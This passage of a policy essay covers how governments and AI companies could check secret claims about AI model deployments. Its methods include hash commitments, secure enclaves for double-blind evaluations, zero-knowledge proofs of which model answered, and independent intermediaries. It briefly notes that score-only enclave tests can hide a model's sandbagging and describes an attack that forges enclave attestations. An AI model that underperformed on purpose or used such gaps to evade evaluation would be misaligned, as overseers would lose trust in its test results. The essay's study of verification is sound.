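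Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can often investigate in ways that members of Congress cannot. They have a legal right to their agency's records and staff who can spend months reading them, and they must report to Congress. An inspector general's review uncovered the Carter Page errors. An inspector general could also check whether the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board had waived weapons tests, or whether officials had written down their reasons before ordering a company to withdraw a model.

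Inspectors general work within the executive branch. The defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though he must tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Their successors know they could be dismissed for displeasing the president, so outsiders should give their reassuring reports less weight.

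### An order that gives no reasons

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 named a legal power but gave no factual grounds. Anthropic did not need to challenge the order in court, because the department soon lifted it. The Export Control Reform Act was the most likely authority for the order, according to Just Security, and that Act exempts the department from the ordinary rules under which judges review agencies. A company that sued could still bring constitutional claims, as Ralls did.

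Even *Egan* would be an awkward precedent for the government, since the Navy had told Egan why it denied him a clearance. When officials give no reasons, judges know only that somebody made a security judgment, which leaves them nothing to defer to. Requiring a short written explanation would add little work. Just Security suggested that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. A company could respond to those points without seeing any intelligence.

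The next step would be to show the company the unclassified evidence. This especially suits a dispute about a jailbreak, because the developer already knows its own safeguards and is unlikely to misuse a description of the flaw. Michael's mistake about Claude suggests that officials would benefit too. If they feared an imminent attack, they could suspend the model first and hear from the company within days. That delay in hearing from the company would be easier to justify than the Pentagon's, because a model on public sale can do harm overnight.

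Classified evidence, such as a report that a hostile service was using Mythos, needs other methods. Unlike terrorism suspects, Anthropic has some staff who could lawfully read such a report if officials agreed that they needed to, because the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, according to Lin's order. For a company without cleared staff, a judge could appoint a special advocate and a cleared engineer. American courts don't routinely do this in civil cases, but since 2015 the judges who approve intelligence wiretaps have been able to call on cleared outside lawyers. Giving the company the gist of the evidence would be harder, because even "A foreign service has obtained access through one of your customers" might reveal the source if the company had only a few dozen customers.

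The *Kadi* test would be useful because judges would check each reason separately, so proof of foreign access to Mythos would not be enough to keep Fable offline too. Deciding on the public record alone would be the worst choice for an order like this one. Judges would have little more than the letter, whereas in the *TikTok* case they had a statute and the government's public evidence. They might have to let a dangerous model return because officials had good reason to keep the evidence secret.

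The speed of a review matters as much as its method. Anthropic waited 17 days for its first ruling in California, 30 days for the D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the exclusion, and 200 days for that court's final judgment. The June order lasted 18 days. For restrictions that short, a deadline for officials to state their reasons would help more than a perfect procedure that starts after the model is back on sale. Even a quick hearing would protect only the company, because foreign customers who lost access would generally have no due process rights in an American court, and the public would learn only what the judge could publish.

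## Checking claims without revealing the secret

Judges, special advocates and inspectors general have to read a secret to check it. Each new reader might leak it, so officials admit as few as they can. Some techniques let an outsider confirm a particular claim about a secret without reading it. Arms control experts have worked on such techniques for decades, because countries that agree to dismantle nuclear warheads want to check each other's warheads without revealing how to build them.

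### Warheads behind an information barrier

Suppose Russia declares that a sealed container holds a warhead. An American inspector could test the claim by measuring the radiation from the container, but a detailed measurement would also reveal much about the weapon's design. An information barrier is a box that holds the detector and a simple computer. The computer compares the reading with criteria that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and turns on a green or red light, which is all the inspector sees. American scientists demonstrated a system of this kind to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000, and Britain and Norway began designing one together in 2007.

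The host fears that the box stores the reading, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. The two sides can build several identical boxes, and the inspector can choose one at random for the measurement and take another home to dismantle. A host who had tampered with the boxes would run a serious risk of being caught.

Even if nobody has tampered with the box, its criteria can be wrong, since a plain lump of plutonium might be heavy enough to turn on the green light. Comparing the object with a genuine warhead is a stricter test. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this without recording the secret. The inspector fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a certain detector, the host secretly preloads that detector with 700, and sets the others in the same way so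 that each should finish at 1,000. If the object is genuine, the inspector sees about 1,000 on every detector, whatever the warhead's shape. A fake that let 500 neutrons through to that first detector would produce a count of 1,200.

The host could try to preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the new one. A host who cheats then has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each round, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping it in all ten of ten rounds. Glaser's group tried the method in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes.

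The comparison still has to start with a genuine warhead. Inspectors might take one from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with dummies. But that is a judgment about how governments behave, which a detector can't confirm. The methods for AI have a similar gap.

### Committing to a document

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit string. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same one. A company can therefore fix the contents of a secret document, such as the unredacted version of a risk report, by publishing its hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

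1. The company generates a random 256-bit number, r, and puts it in front of the full report, R.
2. It computes C = SHA-256(r ‖ R), where ‖ means "followed by", and publishes C somewhere it cannot edit later, such as a newspaper.
3. It keeps r and R secret.
4. After an accident two years later, it gives both to an inspector, who repeats the calculation. If the result is C, the inspector has the report exactly as it stood when the company published the hash.

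The random number, r, stops outsiders from guessing the redacted text. Suppose the redacted version left out only one figure, such as the speed-up of 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's private risk report. Without r, anyone could put each value from 0.00 to 9.99 into the gap and hash all thousand versions in under a second to find the one that matches. With r, they would also have to guess r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

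The company can also commit to each passage separately. It hashes every passage with its own random number, then hashes the results together in pairs until one hash remains. It can later prove that one of 1,024 passages belongs to the report by revealing that passage, its random number and ten other hashes, which take up 320 bytes. A regulator could check the passage on cyberattacks without seeing the one on training methods.

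Anthropic already uses commitments on a large scale. Its models find flaws in open-source software, which attackers could exploit if the company described them before they were repaired. On 2 November 2026 its public ledger held 7,349 entries, each with a hash of the details of one finding. An entry shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers. Anthropic then adds the severity, and when the repair period ends it adds the project's name and the type of flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash.

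The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes. They come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed a hash or listed it. Publishing a hash in a newspaper or through an independent timestamping service would prove that it existed by a certain day. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of ten different reports and later reveal only the most flattering one. Anthropic guards against this by leaving withdrawn entries in the ledger and marking them. A company that published hashes of its risk reports would also need to state from the start which hash was the official one.

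Governments could do the same with reasons they cannot disclose. If the Pentagon had published a hash of its reasons on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, a judge could later have checked that those reasons existed that day. Emil Michael's later memo could not prove this. The Pentagon would have had to do little more than keep r and the exact file safe. But a hash does not force its owner to reveal the document, and a matching hash does not show that an intelligence report is correct. An inspector would learn what officials had read, but not whether their informant was lying.

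### Private tests on private models

Outside testers and AI companies can use a secure enclave to run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. If the testers sent their questions to the company, it could train on them, and if the company sent its model to the testers, they could leak it. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The hardware also signs a hash of the software it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in. Before sending anything, both parties can check this signed statement, called an attestation, to confirm that the enclave is running the program they approved.

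*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Each side kept its secret on its own server, beside a made-up substitute that the other could inspect. A researcher wrote the test program using the substitutes, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The enclave, which used an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, received the encrypted model and questions, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

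The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest was spent reaching agreement. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the enclave itself at under 5%. But the trial protected nothing valuable, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset. It also did not hide the model's architecture. Participants found the technical detail heavy and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

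A pilot in August 2026 used real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces the pilot for Google DeepMind but gives no scores and refers readers to a technical report for the findings. The pilot shows that a large company's lawyers and security staff will accept the method, though accepting it for a small model more than a year old is easier than accepting it for an unreleased one.

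Enclaves replace trust in the other party with trust in the hardware. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that their security then depends on the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and on whether the chip leaks information in ways its designers missed. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they tapped the connection between a processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations, which let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access, which the owner of a data centre has. In the August pilot Google supplied both the cloud and the model, so testers with very sensitive questions might prefer a data centre that Google doesn't own.

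An enclave could have helped in the dispute over Fable 5. Amazon could have put the code and prompts from its report into one, run them on Fable 5 and its rivals, and published how many flaws each model found and whether it wrote an exploit. Within days, the public would have had evidence about uplift that did not come from Anthropic. Like Anthropic's tests, though, this one would have covered only Amazon's prompts, and it would not have shown whether a Chinese group was using Mythos.

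An enclave that releases only the score can also make sandbagging harder to spot, because nobody can check the model's answers for signs of it. Releasing more than the score helps but weakens the secrecy. Even scores can soon reveal the answer key to someone who can run one question at a time, so both sides need to approve each run. This is one reason the half-hour of human agreement will be hard to eliminate.

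### Proving which model replied

A score from an enclave applies to the copy of the model inside it and does not show that the company gives its customers the same model. Zero-knowledge proofs can let customers check this. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works as a fingerprint. For each reply, it then produces a proof that a model with this fingerprint generated the text from the customer's prompt. To verify this, the customer needs only the fingerprint, the prompt, the reply and the proof.

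To make the proof, the provider writes out the whole calculation as equations and encodes the record so that one false step causes errors in a large share of it. Checking a few hundred random places will then almost certainly expose cheating. The proof is called "zero-knowledge" because random numbers mixed into the record keep those places from revealing the weights.

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. At its average speed of 110 tokens a second, FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to do this with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un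 sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's main costs. Later that month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system with different strengths.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main test model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
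| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost of proving | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary processing | 41 to 50 times the computing time; 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it, without a GPU | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Part of the reply checked | One token by default | Every token, the random choices and the stopping point |
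| Secrecy | Hides the weights but not the architecture | None; about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights |

At Sable's price, proving the answers to a 10,000-question safety test would cost about $640, which an evaluator could easily afford. Proving the answers to a million customer requests a day would cost $64,000 a day, and most customers would not pay for it. Answers from frontier models may also cost more to prove than answers from the models in the table.

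The larger obstacle is that both systems prove a calculation in whole numbers, whereas companies normally run their models in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests handled at once. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number model chose a different next token from the ordinary model 6.8% and 9.4% of the time on two sets of texts. If such differences occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than one time in a thousand. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's first choices, none matched at every position. An honest company would therefore fail the strict check unless it served the whole-number version, which can be less accurate. Sable's scored 1.4 percentage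 points lower than the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Song's system, which is not Anthropic's despite its name, leaves the ordinary arithmetic unchanged and checks random samples of it, allowing for rounding error. If a provider falsifies a fraction σ of the work, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. If half the work is false, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider who tried 2⁶⁴ times to get lucky samples would succeed with a probability of only about 1 in 2 trillion. But by design the proof tolerates cheating on less than half of the work. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 691 samples, about 6.6 times as many. The prototype is also far from practical, since it needed 450 seconds of GPU time to prove one response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

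Other checks take less computation, but fewer outsiders can use them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, covers one of these, recomputation, in which a checker runs the calculation again. Song notes that this works when the checker has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, and customers of a closed model never have all three.

FlashProve could let UK AISI publish the fingerprint of a model it had tested, so customers could confirm they were getting the same one. Regulators could also check that a company served only approved models. However, a fingerprint would not show whether the test was good, and it might not cover the safeguards. A proof about the weights alone might not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because the classifiers that guard Fable 5 are separate models. Song leaves the output of separate classifiers out of the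 first version of his system, though a provider could commit to each classifier as another model.

The software is also new. FlashProve's team proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. Anthropic warns that the time the software takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. It calls the code an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plan to use it in Claude.

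### Intermediaries, delays and tiers

A single calculation cannot settle most disputes about deployment decisions, so people have to do the checking. A trusted intermediary can examine the secret and publish an agreed kind of verdict. For example, Anthropic keeps a ledger of possible software flaws found by Claude and sends many of them to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce them. By November 2026 the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of the ones they reviewed. Outsiders can learn from this that Claude's findings are mostly real, without seeing the unrepaired flaws.

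The firms had reviewed only about one in six candidates, and Anthropic says human review limits its pace. It had reported 3,225 flaws to maintainers without that check. Anthropic also hires the firms itself, so the 629 flaws that maintainers have since patched are better evidence than the firms' verdicts. In a dispute between a company and a government, each could name one expert, and those two could choose a third, as often happens in commercial arbitration. The experts would need a few days and perhaps security clearances, and the public would still have to trust their competence.

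Delayed release does less harm if the secret loses its value with time. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee announces its decision the same day, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement after the committee began publishing transcripts in the 1990s. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that newer members conformed more but also came better prepared. Officials who decide on AI models might react in both ways.

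Under a similar timetable for a withdrawn model, officials could publish the legal basis at once, the reasons within weeks and the test results after a year. Most AI evidence would no longer be useful after five years. Because officials might break their promise to publish, they could leave a sealed copy and its random number with a court or national archive that had orders to publish them. The court or archive could check the copy against a hash from the day of the decision. These steps would not help the company while its model is off the market.

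Graded disclosure gives different readers different amounts of the same material. Some American intelligence reports have a "tear line", with sources and methods above it and a version for readers with lower clearances below it. An official could write a warning about a model this way and send the lower part to the developer. This takes little extra work if the author plans for it, but much more if someone has to remove the secrets later.

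Readers of the less restricted part cannot tell whether the more restricted part would change their minds. A cryptographic commitment would not have exposed the understatement that METR found in Anthropic's August risk report, because the public and private texts were both genuine. A graded system therefore needs at least one independent reader who sees the full version and is allowed to tell the public when the summary misleads.
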